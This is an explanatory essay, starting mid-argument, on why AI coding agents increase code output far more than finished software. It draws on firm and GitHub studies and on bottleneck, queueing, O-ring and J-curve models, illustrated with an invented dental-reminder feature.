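The researchers' further claim that the additional apps have brought consumers little benefit of any kind seems too strong. They base it on the finding that neither total use nor the share of apps with a modest audience has risen. The share of iPhone apps reaching ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, but a 50 percent rise in the number of apps is enough to offset that, and the number had at least doubled by April 2026. So more new apps than before are probably finding some audience, with fewer users each. Ratings are also a crude measure of value, since an app built for a choir of 30 people may be very useful to them and never receive a rating. And three months is a short time for users to discover an app and for its developer to respond to complaints.

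### Finished work at 718 companies

Most professional software never appears in a store or a public GitHub project. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied work inside companies, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The events include commits, pull requests, calendar meetings and entries in Jira, an issue tracker. The data also show which firms used Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code.

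Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares firms that have adopted the tools with firms that adopt later or not at all. The comparison is fair if the timing of adoption is unrelated to how a firm was about to grow. They argue that the timing mostly depends on how long a firm takes over security checks, legal approval and small pilots. That is plausible, although a firm preparing for a busy year might rush the approvals.

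AI assistants (autocomplete and chat) increased the lines of code firms added by 12 percent, commits by 9 percent and pull requests by 5 percent, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents increased lines added by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent, and all three increases were significant.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved Jira issues. A company resolves an issue when the code is deployed in the real product, so the dental company would close the one about text reminders only once practices could use them. The researchers also counted epics, which are whole features or projects made up of many issues. After firms adopted agents, both counts rose, but by too little to distinguish from chance. The estimates rule out an increase in output of more than 12 percent.

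Finished work may have grown even though the result is not statistically significant. If it grew by 10 percent while pull requests grew by 23 percent, almost half of the gain in pull requests became finished work. The data are compatible with that and with no growth in finished work, but not with the entire gain in coding becoming finished work.

Firms could also have used the gain to do the same work with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. They can rule out a decline of more than 2.9 percent among all employees, whom they counted through LinkedIn profiles. Among engineers, whom they counted by activity in the Jellyfish data, they can rule out only a decline of more than 13.8 percent. A firm with 100 engineers could have lost a dozen without contradicting that estimate, so firms may have used some of the gain to shrink their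 engineering teams.

The pattern has appeared in more than one version of the research. Jellyfish described a preliminary version that covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. Coding sped up, but the number of features shipped did not rise significantly. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a revision of November 14, 2026, with data up to August on 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff had just published an essay arguing that developers now produce code faster than they can read it. He wrote that the new version supported his main argument and corrected one of his other claims.

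### What happens in review

Demirer and colleagues infer a bottleneck from the shrinking gains, but they did not time the later stages. Chen and Stratton directly measured one of those stages, code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review limits how much of the extra code becomes finished work.

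A queue can form in review just because more code arrives. The developers at the dental company might open 23 percent more pull requests while the two people who know the scheduling code have no more time to review them. Faster coding mostly makes the queue longer on a team like the one a junior engineer described to Chen and Stratton, where only one senior colleague could approve changes and got to the junior's work about once a week.

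Reviewers requested nearly twice as many changes per pull request after agents arrived, while the size of pull requests stayed the same, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the paper. The main estimates also imply that size changed little. If lines of code rise by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent, the average pull request grows by only about 6 percent. With 23 percent more pull requests, developers would have well over twice as many corrections to make in total. Higher volume alone would not explain why each pull request needs more correction, and if anything, overloaded reviewers might be expected to comment less. The increase per pull request therefore suggests that the drafts were worse, or at least further from what reviewers would accept.

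Other causes could produce the same numbers. Reviewers may be stricter with code when they suspect that an AI wrote it. They may also have to ask more questions because the person who opened the pull request did not write the code and can't explain it well. Pipeline Mag also mentions the possibility that some companies tightened their approval rules after outages. If that happened around the time they adopted agents, the estimated effect of the agents would include the effect of the new rules.

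What a company should do depends on the cause. If the problem is the queue, more reviewers would help, and AI review might too. AI review is already common. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub as reporting that more than one in five reviews on its platform involve an agent. But if the drafts are poor, an AI reviewer may find the faults sooner without reducing the work of fixing them. A better coding agent, or a developer who checks its work before asking for a review, would do more good. Neither remedy helps much if the rules require approval from one senior engineer who reviews code only on Fridays.

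### Why the two studies differ

Both studies find that much of the gain in coding does not reach finished software, but their estimates of the coding gain differ greatly. The table compares synchronous agents on GitHub with agents at the firms.

| | Developers on public GitHub | 718 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopts | An individual | A company |
| Lines of code | +741% | +30% |
| Commits | +109% | +20% |
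| Pull requests | +65% | +23% |
| Final measure | Releases, +20% | Resolved issues, no significant change; more than +12% ruled out |

The most important reason, which Chen and Stratton give themselves, is probably that they measure what happens when a company adopts an agent, and not everyone at the company then uses it. If 40 of 100 engineers use the agent and each makes 50 percent more commits, the company's commits rise by 20 percent. In an earlier analysis, they dated adoption from the day a company began using a business license for Copilot or Cursor, which may be long before most of its engineers open the tool. Demirer and colleagues start counting when a particular person uses an agent, usually by choice.

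The averaging method widens the gap. The GitHub figure of 109 percent gives great weight to people who had made less than one commit a week, whereas a company's total depends mostly on its busiest engineers. The weighted estimate of roughly 70 percent is still far above 20 percent. Part of the remaining difference may come from the type of work. Many public projects are small, and their owners can build whatever an agent is good at, while engineers at a company work with colleagues on established code and build features that somebody has requested.

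The firms' experience with earlier AI tools may also matter. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) examined open-source projects that began accepting pull requests from agents, mostly in the spring and early summer of 2025. They separated 401 projects with no trace of earlier AI tools from 117 that already used an AI editor such as Cursor, and matched each group with similar projects that had no agents. In the projects new to AI, monthly commits rose by 36 percent and lines added by 77 percent. In the projects that already had an AI editor, commits rose by 3 percent and lines added fell by 6 percent, neither clearly different from zero. Many companies bought an AI assistant before they bought an agent, so they may resemble the second group.

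This comparison is uncertain because the projects with AI editors differed in other ways. They were busier and much more popular, with a median of 423 GitHub stars (similar to bookmarks) compared with 68 for the others. Maintainers of popular projects tend to be more selective about what they merge, whatever tools the developers used before. The group with AI editors was also small, so its estimate for commits is compatible with anything from a fall of about 14 percent to a rise of about 23 percent, a range that includes what Chen and Stratton found at companies.

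The comparison groups could bias the two studies' estimates in opposite directions. Private use of agents at firms that have not officially adopted one would make Chen and Stratton's estimates too small. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by using controls from a year earlier, but their estimates could include the effects of anything else that changed developers' activity between the two years.

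The studies also measure finished work differently, one by releases and the other by closed issues. A release can contain one small correction or 50 new features, and a team that publishes monthly will have twelve releases a year however fast it works. If that team sped up, counting releases would miss the gain, but counting issues would show it because the team would close more of them each month. Issue counts can mislead too, since a company can make issues larger or smaller. But the two measures would have to fail in different ways to produce the same shortfall, so the two studies together make it more credible than either could alone.

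Osmani cites data from the code-analysis company GitClear in which AI use is associated with about four times as much code but only around 12 percent more productivity. GitClear acknowledges that part of the 12 percent reflects the stronger developers in its AI group. Scientific American describes a report by Multitudes, another company that analyzes engineering work. Engineers in that report merged 27.2 percent more pull requests but also made 19.6 percent more commits outside their usual hours. The report does not prove that AI caused either change. Some of the increase in weekly output may come from longer hours rather than faster work, and a count of commits or pull requests can't distinguish the two.

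### Output that the counts may miss

One objection to both studies is that public code is not typical of commercial code. Demirer and colleagues could also identify only 24.2 percent of the people who used GitHub's asynchronous agent in November 2025. Those people did 72.9 percent of their agent work in public projects, so the researchers saw most of it. They could not observe the remaining users' work, for which the company data are the better guide. In those data, the effect on finished work was, if anything, weaker.

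Issues may also have become larger. If an engineer with an agent now handles as one issue what she would once have divided into three, the count stays the same while the work triples. Chen and Stratton tested this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average predicted time did not change after firms adopted AI, which is good evidence against a large shift to bigger issues. The predictions may miss improvements that nobody wrote into the request, such as when an engineer uses the time she saved to write more tests for the text reminders. Jellyfish suggested something similar as one reason why faster coding had not led to more features. It also suggested that cautious companies were possibly using AI mainly for minor bugs and maintenance.

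Better software would be a gain even if there were no more of it, but neither study provides much evidence about quality. Demirer and colleagues have only ratings and downloads, and a count of resolved issues doesn't show how well the features work. Jellyfish reported that the preliminary version of Chen and Stratton's research found no apparent decline in code quality. The later finding that reviewers send back more changes does not necessarily contradict this. If reviewers catch the additional faults, the software that reaches customers may be as good as before, but review and correction will take more time.

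People may also need time to learn how to use agents well. Electric motors and computers took years to raise productivity in many industries, and 30 weeks may not be enough to see a company reorganize its work. In the GitHub data, the effect on commits among the earliest Claude Code users declined and then leveled off over the summer and fall of 2025. It rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in late November. Early autocomplete users, whose model did not change during the study, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, not practice, caused most of the later growth. That may be true of individuals writing code, but companies may still learn to review and release it faster. The increase in releases did build up gradually after developers adopted agents.

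The same episode shows how quickly these figures can become outdated. The GitHub activity and the company data both end in March 2026, and the developers in the GitHub study had all adopted their tools by December 2025, so neither set of estimates covers the models released since then. A stronger model will probably raise the amount of code again. Its effect on finished software is harder to predict and depends on why reviews slowed down. If drafts needed too many corrections, a model that writes cleaner ones could raise the share of the gain that reaches users. If too few people have the authority to approve changes, a better model would add to their queue.

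### What the extra code costs later

After software is released, someone has to maintain the code for as long as people use it. Programmers call the future work that hasty code creates "technical debt". Agarwal and colleagues estimated it with SonarQube, a program that inspects code without running it. SonarQube flags likely faults and bad coding habits. It also scores cognitive complexity, which is how hard the code is for a person to follow. The score rises when conditions sit inside other conditions. The reminder feature would get a high score if it checked whether the patient is a child, inside that check whether the parents share a phone number, and inside that one whether the appointment has moved.

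After projects began using agents, code complexity rose by 35 percent in those new to AI and by 43 percent in those that already had an AI editor. Warnings rose by 18 percent in the first group and 19 percent in the second, though the increase in the second, smaller group could have been chance. The researchers controlled for the amount of code, so growth in the code should not explain these increases. Duplicated code hardly changed, which suggests that the agents were writing convoluted code more than they were copying and pasting. Comments, the notes that explain code to human readers, also became about 22 percent denser in the projects that already had AI editors, which may help future maintainers somewhat.

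In the projects that already had AI editors, commits were 16 to 28 percent higher in the first few months with agents. By the sixth month, the estimates for commits had turned negative, while code complexity was still elevated. The earlier work on Cursor that Agarwal and colleagues modeled their study on also found a temporary increase in speed and more technical debt.

These results suggest that the more complex code could take more work to maintain, but the study did not measure how long it took to fix bugs in it. An agent may also be able to work with convoluted code that would exhaust a person, in which case some of that extra work would never be needed. In the projects with AI editors, complexity was already higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request, so agents may not be responsible for all of the increase. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation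 of their method.

Faults will also accumulate if developers stop checking code because an agent wrote it, however good the draft is. Awan (2026) looked for signs of this by comparing how 669 developers in 103 projects worked before and after agents arrived, using 228 developers in projects without agent activity over the same period as controls. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development rather than to agents.

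The changes specific to projects with agents were mostly encouraging. Developers wrote pull request descriptions that were 76.8 percent longer, did somewhat better on all three measures of testing, and put about as much effort into coding as before. The longer descriptions are weak evidence of greater care, since an AI can write them in seconds. The increase in testing is more useful if the tests check what the software is supposed to do, not just what the agent's code does.

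The finding about reviews depends on which projects served as controls. A project without visible agent activity may still have developers who use AI privately, and reviewers who paste a colleague's code into a chatbot and approve it if nothing turns up. If so, AI could be contributing to the wider trend, and comparing the two groups would not reveal it. The trend is also the opposite of what Chen and Stratton saw at companies, where reviews became slower and stricter after agents arrived. Companies answer to paying customers and may have tightened their rules, so that the extra code waits longer for release. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, can accept the extra code when many pull requests arrive by reading each one less closely.

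## Why one slow step limits the whole gain

Arithmetic explains some of the gap between the growth in code and the growth in finished software. When a tool speeds up one step of a job, the other steps take as long as before and make up more of the total time. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can work on at the same time.

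### Amdahl's law

If a step takes up a share f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes S times faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose the text reminders take the dental company 100 hours of work, 30 of them coding. An agent that makes coding ten times faster cuts those 30 hours to 3. The feature then takes 73 hours instead of 100, a speed-up of 1.37 times. If coding took no time, 70 hours would remain and the speed-up would be 1.43 times, so even a perfect coding agent would save only three more hours. If coding is 21 percent of the work, the share Meyer's monitoring software recorded, the largest possible speed-up is about 1.27 times. To make the whole job ten times faster, agents would have to take over at least 90 percent of it.

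In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) applies the law to work with AI agents. He assumes that a fixed share of the decisions in any task are new to the agent, so a person has to make them. A better agent then reduces the human hours per feature, but a project twice as large still takes twice as many human hours. Human effort stops growing with the size of the project only if the share of new decisions falls to zero. Assuming a fixed share may be too pessimistic, because people can reuse decisions. Once the company has decided whether to text a fourteen-year-old or their parent, it has probably settled who gets the emails too.

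Amdahl's law gives the gain in output only if people can spend the time they save on the other steps. A developer who works alone can do this, since the 27 hours she saves on one feature go toward the next. In a company, different people often do different steps. If the two people who review the scheduling code already have no spare time, a developer who writes it faster can't give them the hours she saves, so the company finishes no more features than before.

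### A queue for review

The simplest model of a queue shows what happens when code arrives faster and review capacity stays fixed. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 pull requests a week, and developers used to submit 70 but now submit 86. That is a 23 percent increase, the same as Chen and Stratton found after companies adopted agents. If pull requests arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, the average time from submission to the end of the review is

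time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

This time rises from 1/30 of a week to 1/14, making it about 2.1 times as long. In a 40-hour week, that is a change from 80 minutes to almost three hours. These figures are illustrative, and real reviews usually take much longer because reviewers have other work to do.

The delay doubles, but the reviewers still get through all 86 pull requests, so a queue can explain slower reviews without explaining why finished work hardly grew. That would require reviewers to be at or near their limit, or each pull request to need more attention. Chen and Stratton found signs that pull requests did need more attention, with more comments and more changes sent back. If each review took 15 percent more of the reviewers' time, their capacity would fall from 100 to about 87 a week, and the average delay would jump to about a week. If each took 20 percent more, capacity would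 fall to 83, less than the 86 arriving, and the queue would grow every week until reviewers began to skim or developers held back their work.

### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

In the queue, no amount of extra code can make up for a missing reviewer. In practice it sometimes can, a little. An agent can write additional tests that save the reviewer time, or produce three versions so that she can choose the clearest. Economists describe this kind of partial replacement with a constant-elasticity production function. Demirer and colleagues use one for each stage of software production after the first:

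y = [a·x^r + (1 − a)·e^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here x is the output of the previous stage, e is the effort people put in at this stage, and y is the result. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much the stage depends on x. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of x can replace e. When σ is close to zero, whichever of x and e is scarcer determines y. At σ = 1 or above, enough code could make up for any shortage of effort, and y would have no upper limit.

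Demirer and colleagues estimated σ at 0.25 from the way the gains shrank between lines of code and releases on GitHub. To see what this number implies, give both inputs equal weight (a = 1/2) and set x, e and y to 1 before AI. Then:

1. With σ = 0.25, r = −0.75/0.25 = −3.
2. If AI supplies unlimited code, x grows without bound and x^(−3) falls to zero. Only the effort term, 1/2, remains in the brackets.
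3. The stage's output is (1/2)^(−1/3), the cube root of 2, or 1.26. Unlimited code raises it by at most 26 percent.
4. A second stage of the same kind receives x = 1.26, and 1.26^(−3) is 1/2. The brackets now contain 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/4.
5. Its output is (3/4)^(−1/3) = 1.10, a gain of 10 percent.

Most of this gain comes from the first doubling of the amount of code, which raises the first stage's output by 21 percent. Increasing the supply further, even without limit, adds only another 5 percentage points. Help at a late stage does far more. If a tool made people at the second stage 25 percent more effective, with nothing else changed, final output would rise by about 10 percent, almost exactly as much as it would with unlimited code. A company might therefore gain more from a modest improvement in how it tests and releases software than from a faster coding agent.

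The equal weights are only for illustration and don't fit GitHub. Synchronous agents raised pull requests there by 65 percent, well over the 26 percent ceiling. One reason is probably that these agents also help with later stages, for instance by summarizing changes. Another is that some stages depend mostly on the code they receive. If incoming code had a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the ceiling would be 115 percent.

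Demirer and colleagues also hold human effort at the later stages fixed, which they call a significant simplification. Suppose a developer who used to split her time equally between coding and a single later stage now spends all of it on the later stage. Her effort there doubles, and with unlimited code her output could rise to 2.52 times its old level, compared with 1.26 times if that effort had stayed fixed. So whether people can move to the slow step matters about as much as how good the coding agent is.

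### O-rings and weak links

These calculations concern how much work gets done, but a single mistake can also ruin work that is otherwise good. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components, exploded because cold weather made its O-rings, a type of rubber seal, malfunction. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) named a model after these seals, in which a product keeps its full value only if every task goes well. He gave each task a quality between 0 and 1, the average share of the product's value that remains after it, and multiplied the qualities together. Ten tasks at 0.95 each leave 60 percent of the value. If one task's quality halves to 0.475, the value of the whole product also halves.

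Kremer's explanation for the large productivity gap between rich and poor countries assumes that quantity cannot replace quality. Two mediocre chefs, for example, cannot do the job of one good one. AI agents weaken this assumption because a developer can have an agent write ten drafts for little money. But the extra drafts help only if she can tell which one is good, so the quality of the result depends on her checking.

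In a variant of the model where tasks follow one another, the most skilled people work at the end, because a mistake there wastes everything that came before. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, who let assistants prepare the canvas and paint most of a figure, then did the face and hands himself. Having a senior engineer approve code fits this pattern. The reason for it changes somewhat when an agent can redo a draft in minutes, since spoiling the draft then wastes little work. But a late mistake can still damage the dental practices' trust if the wrong people get texts.

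Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applied similar reasoning to whole economies in *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* (revised version published in 2011). Industries buy from one another, so a problem in one, such as an unreliable power supply, reduces output in many others. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

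Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculated how much an economy would gain if machines became infinitely good at some of its tasks and nothing else changed. They use the same formula that gives the 26 percent ceiling, with the tasks' share of total costs as the weight and an assumed elasticity of 0.3. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output, and making everything it does infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1 percent. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by just under a fifth.

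They cite the share of US business income that goes to computers as evidence that other inputs limit the value of computing power. That share peaked at around 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to about 3 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously and become far cheaper. If firms could easily have replaced other inputs with computing, they would have spent a growing share of their income on it. This supports an elasticity below one for past computers. The value of 0.3 they use comes from research on capital and labor in general, so its closeness to the GitHub estimate of 0.25 does not confirm either number for AI.

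### When freed time improves the rest

Kremer treats a worker's quality at a task as given. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models it as depending on the time she spends on the task. She divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks, and her output depends on the product of their qualities. When a machine takes over one task, she can spend more time on the others and do them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and prepares more carefully for a difficult negotiation.

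In an invented example, the dental company's developer writes, tests and documents a feature, each at a quality of 0.8. The feature's overall quality is the product of the three, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. An agent then takes over the writing at a quality of 0.7, and she uses the time she saves to raise testing and documentation to 0.9 each. The overall quality rises to 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.57, an improvement of 11 percent even though the agent writes worse code than she did. Someone who compared only her code with the agent's would think she should keep writing it herself.

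For the same reason, a company's decision whether to automate one task affects its decision about the next. Once the agent writes the code, any time the developer saves on documentation can go into testing, which now matters more. Gans and Goldfarb find that companies may therefore do best to automate several tasks at once, even if the machines improve only gradually. In their model, the remaining human tasks can also become more valuable, which affects pay.

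The focus mechanism works only if the machine saves people time. In METR's early-2025 trial it apparently did not. Later agents probably do, but people may use that time to start another feature instead of improving the current one. Awan found that developers in projects with agents did somewhat better on testing. This could reflect more care, but the agents may have written the tests.

### Why the gains could come late

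All these limits depend on people continuing to do some of the work. A bottleneck results from how a company currently divides the work, which the company can change. If an AI system became good enough to approve code, or if the company stopped requiring a person to approve every change, review would no longer limit output. The models that explain today's small gains therefore also predict much larger gains later, as long as agents keep taking over more of the steps.

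The table shows the highest possible output, relative to the level before AI, when machines do a given share of the work at unlimited speed. The middle column uses Amdahl's law, so all the freed time moves to the remaining work. The right-hand column uses an elasticity of 0.25 and keeps human effort on the remaining work fixed.

| Share automated | Freed time moves | Human effort fixed |
|---|---|---|
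| 50% | 2.0 | 1.26 |
| 75% | 4.0 | 1.59 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.15 |
| 95% | 20 | 2.71 |
| 99% | 100 | 4.64 |
| 100% | no ceiling | no ceiling |

In both columns, going from 90 to 99 percent adds more than the first 90 percent did. A company that gained 26 percent by automating half its work would badly underestimate the gain from the other half if it expected another 26 percent.

Philip Trammell reached a similar conclusion from how people learn on the job. In *Workflows and Automation*, he argues that doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones, so automating the first few adds little or nothing. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes his example of a programmer who must debug code she did not write. Suppose she used to spend four hours writing code and four debugging it. If an AI writes the code and she debugs it at half her usual speed because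 it is unfamiliar, debugging takes eight hours and she saves no time. If the AI also does the debugging, she saves all eight hours.

Checking can also produce late gains. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats work as a series of steps in a fixed order, where a person has to check what an AI produces. The AI can do several steps in a row, called a "chain", and the person checks only the last result.

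Suppose a developer takes 30 minutes to write a function and another 30 to write its tests. Checking an agent's attempt takes her 20 minutes, whether it covers one step or both. The agent succeeds at each step 60 percent of the time and tries again whenever it fails. If she checks each step separately, each takes an average of 20/0.6, or 33 minutes, which is slower than the 30 minutes she needs by hand. If the agent does both steps before she checks, it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and the pair takes an average of 20/0.36, or 56 minutes, instead of 60. Handing over a step can therefore save time when the agent also does the next one, even if handing over that step alone would not.

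Improving the agent saves her no time until its success rate reaches about 58 percent per step, because below that she does better working by hand. At 60 percent she saves 4 minutes, and at 90 percent she saves 35. Someone who saw only the early improvements would conclude that agents don't help with this work.

Even so, the time she saves doesn't jump at 58 percent. She abruptly changes how she works, but both ways take an hour at that point, and the savings grow gradually from there. Jones and Tonetti observe the same about whole economies. Firms switch to a machine when it costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. The gain comes afterward, because machines improve faster than people. Output would leap overnight only if something else changed suddenly, such as if a much better model came out or a rule requiring a person to approve every change were dropped.

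Demirer, Horton and colleagues found some support for chains in data on business processes and occupations. AI does neighboring steps more often than chance would predict, and it is more likely to do a given step when it also does the steps around it. This is evidence that people use AI in chains, but it doesn't show that large gains follow. The model also depends on checking a long chain taking no longer than checking a short one. That is doubtful for code, because a careful reviewer reads more when the agent has written more. If checking time grew in proportion to the length of the chain, most of the advantage would disappear.

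A more basic weakness in the argument for late gains is that the last human steps may be the hardest for AI to do. Removing one bottleneck can also expose another. If the dental company released ten times as many features, the receptionists would still have to learn them.

It could also take a very long time to find out whether machines will eventually do every task. Jones and Tonetti simulated one future in which they do and another in which people always keep about 3 percent of tasks. When they based the simulation on the past record of American business as a whole, the two futures were indistinguishable for 75 years. When they assumed that all machines would improve as fast as computers have, incomes exploded before 2060 if no essential task remained for people. Their paper is a preliminary version from March 2026, and the dates depend heavily on the assumptions, but the simulations show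 that slow growth today is compatible with either future.

### The productivity J-curve

Another possibility is that companies are already producing something valuable that the counts leave out. A company that adopts a major new technology must also retrain people, reorganize work and build new systems. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) points out that official statistics mostly miss these investments. Measured productivity looks too low at first, because the statistics include the hours spent reorganizing but not what people build in those hours. Later it looks too high, because the unrecorded investments raise output. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, in the shape of a J.

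At the dental company, two engineers might spend six months writing thorough automatic tests so that agents can safely change old code. The company would finish fewer features during those months, but the tests would speed up work on every later feature. Counts of resolved issues or releases would show only the drop in output.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that, after adjusting for uncounted investments related to computer hardware and software, US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure. In the 2018 working paper, written years before coding agents existed, they found that the corresponding effect for AI was small but growing.

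Demirer, Horton and colleagues describe their chains as one possible cause of a J-curve. But in their model early improvements in AI have little effect, while in the original J-curve they have more effect than the statistics show. A company with a flat feature count could be wasting its money or investing it wisely, depending on what its engineers are doing in the meantime.

### What would tell these explanations apart

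National statistics can't yet show whether a lasting bottleneck is limiting the gain from AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, judged that AI's effect on US productivity growth was still small and that the recent pickup probably had older causes. A lasting bottleneck would produce that result, but so would the early part of a J-curve. A simpler explanation is that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which the paper also reports.

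Experiments inside companies would reveal more. A company could give all its teams the same agent and randomly choose some to release low-risk changes after automatic tests, without a human reviewer. If those teams released much more software with no more faults, the approval rule was the bottleneck, and the company could remove it. If faults rose, or finished features piled up waiting for the people who install them, the limit would lie elsewhere. In a similar recent experiment, Kim and colleagues gave startups the same AI tools and training and varied only what the founders learned about reorganizing their work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues cite the results as evidence that technology brings benefits mainly when organizations change with it. Startups have few entrenched rules, though, so a hospital or a bank might respond much less.

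The opposite experiment would keep the rules fixed and give some teams a better model, then follow their work until customers used it. That would help show whether reviews are slow because the drafts are poor or because reviewers are short of time.

To test for a J-curve, researchers would need to know how many hours engineers spend on tests, documentation and new procedures. If there is a J-curve, those hours should rise before output does, and the companies that invest most should later gain most. Gans calls for similar records of the time people spend on each task before and after adopting AI, and for measures of how well they do the tasks that remain. These would also show whether testing and review improve as agents take over other tasks, as they should if the focus mechanism is at work.

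Anyone who expects the gains to come later should say in advance what evidence would count against that prediction, because otherwise they can answer any disappointing result with "not yet". One possible test uses the share of pull requests that companies release without human review or correction. If that share rose from a tenth to most pull requests and the output of finished software still grew no faster, it would be hard to defend the idea that human review was holding output back.

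## Why the end of a project takes most of the effort

Programmers were already joking forty years ago about how slow the end of a project was, though a shortage of reviewers can also slow it down. Addy Osmani's late-2024 essay *The 70% problem* describes how people who were not engineers used AI to get about 70 percent of the way to a working program surprisingly fast, then stalled. When they asked the AI to fix a small bug, the fix broke something else, and repairing that created two more problems. Experienced engineers did better because they kept correcting the AI's work and adding the cases it had missed.

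Osmani raised the figure in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* (2026), reporting that agents now completed 80 percent or more of some new projects, though he had not seen the same in large existing programs. Agents made fewer syntax errors, but they still built on wrong assumptions and left teams with code that nobody understood.

Both percentages are one practitioner's impressions. Osmani took the first from a post on Twitter. He uses the second sometimes for how close a project is to completion and sometimes for how much of its code AI wrote, though a program can be entirely AI-written and still half finished. The 2026 essay also gives two incompatible results for the same poll of 5,000 developers: that 44 percent wrote less than a tenth of their code by hand, and that 44 percent wrote more than nine tenths by hand. Osmani's descriptions of what goes wrong are more useful than his numbers,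 and they point to several separate causes.

### Rare cases

The dental company's reminders work for a patient with one appointment and one mobile phone. They also have to work when the number is a landline, when the clocks change overnight, and when the receptionist moves the appointment an hour after the text goes out. Cases like these, known as the long tail, are individually rare but common when taken together.

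Suppose the feature meets 1,000 kinds of situation, and the k-th most common occurs in proportion to 1/k. The second kind then comes up half as often as the first, and the tenth a tenth as often. The share of use that the n commonest kinds cover is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000)

If every kind takes the same effort to handle, the work adds up like this:

| Kinds handled | Share of use covered | Share of effort spent |
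|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 1% |
| 100 | 69% | 10% |
| 500 | 91% | 50% |
| 928 | 99% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

The last 900 kinds take 90 percent of the effort and cover 31 percent of use, although none of them is harder than the first hundred. A draft that handles only the first hundred will get through most demonstrations, so it looks much closer to completion than it is. (That it covers almost exactly Osmani's 70 percent is a coincidence.)

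Developers also have to discover the rare kinds. The rarest of the thousand kinds comes up about once in 7,500 messages. A practice that sends 200 reminders a week would see it once every 37 weeks on average, and faster coding doesn't shorten that wait. An agent can list some unusual cases in advance, but it may miss others.

Assuming that each kind of case takes equal effort is a simplification, because one good decision can cover hundreds of kinds. For example, the company could make the program send no text when anything about a record looks odd, and instead add the patient to a list for the receptionist to phone. This would finish the feature much sooner by leaving part of the work to the receptionist.

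The best-known field data come from Ed Adams's 1984 study of failures in nine of IBM's most widely used software products. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, grouped the faults by how often a user would run into them. The rarest, which a user would meet less than once in 1,580 years of use, accounted for 61.6 percent of the fixes but only 2.9 percent of the failures that a typical user would see. The most common, which turned up at least once every five years, accounted for 1.4 percent of the fixes and 53.7 percent of the failures. Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, concluded from Adams's work that removing more than 60 percent of the errors in such a product could reduce its failure rate by less than 3 percent.

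IBM's faults had an even longer tail than those in the invented example. In Cobb and Mills's table, the most common 9 percent of faults caused 85 percent of the failures. But the data count fixes rather than hours, and they cover only faults that survived testing and reached released products, leaving out everything the programmers had handled before then. The data are also old, and Derek Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, called the data set tiny, though one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software.

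Adams's data confirm that most faults are rare, but also suggest that fixing all of them may not be worthwhile. How many of the rare faults a company should fix depends partly on how many customers it has. A fault that one user meets every 5,000 years will turn up about twice a year among 10,000 users. The decision also depends on how much harm each fault does, which the failure counts don't measure. A reminder that arrives twice is a nuisance, but one that tells a patient's employer about her treatment could drive away the company's customers.

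Self-driving cars have a similar problem with rare cases. Google began its project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. By early 2026 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities, partly because it limited where its cars drive, which is another way to reduce the number of rare cases. Osmani was therefore too dismissive when he said at the time that cars whose drivers must keep watching the road were everywhere, while cars that need no driver were "still mostly vaporware". The comparison with software is limited, because a car has to handle a strange situation within a second, while a program can often stop and ask someone.

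### Requirements nobody wrote down

The receptionist asked for a text the day before each visit. She did not mention that a mother with three children should get one message rather than three, because it was obvious to her.

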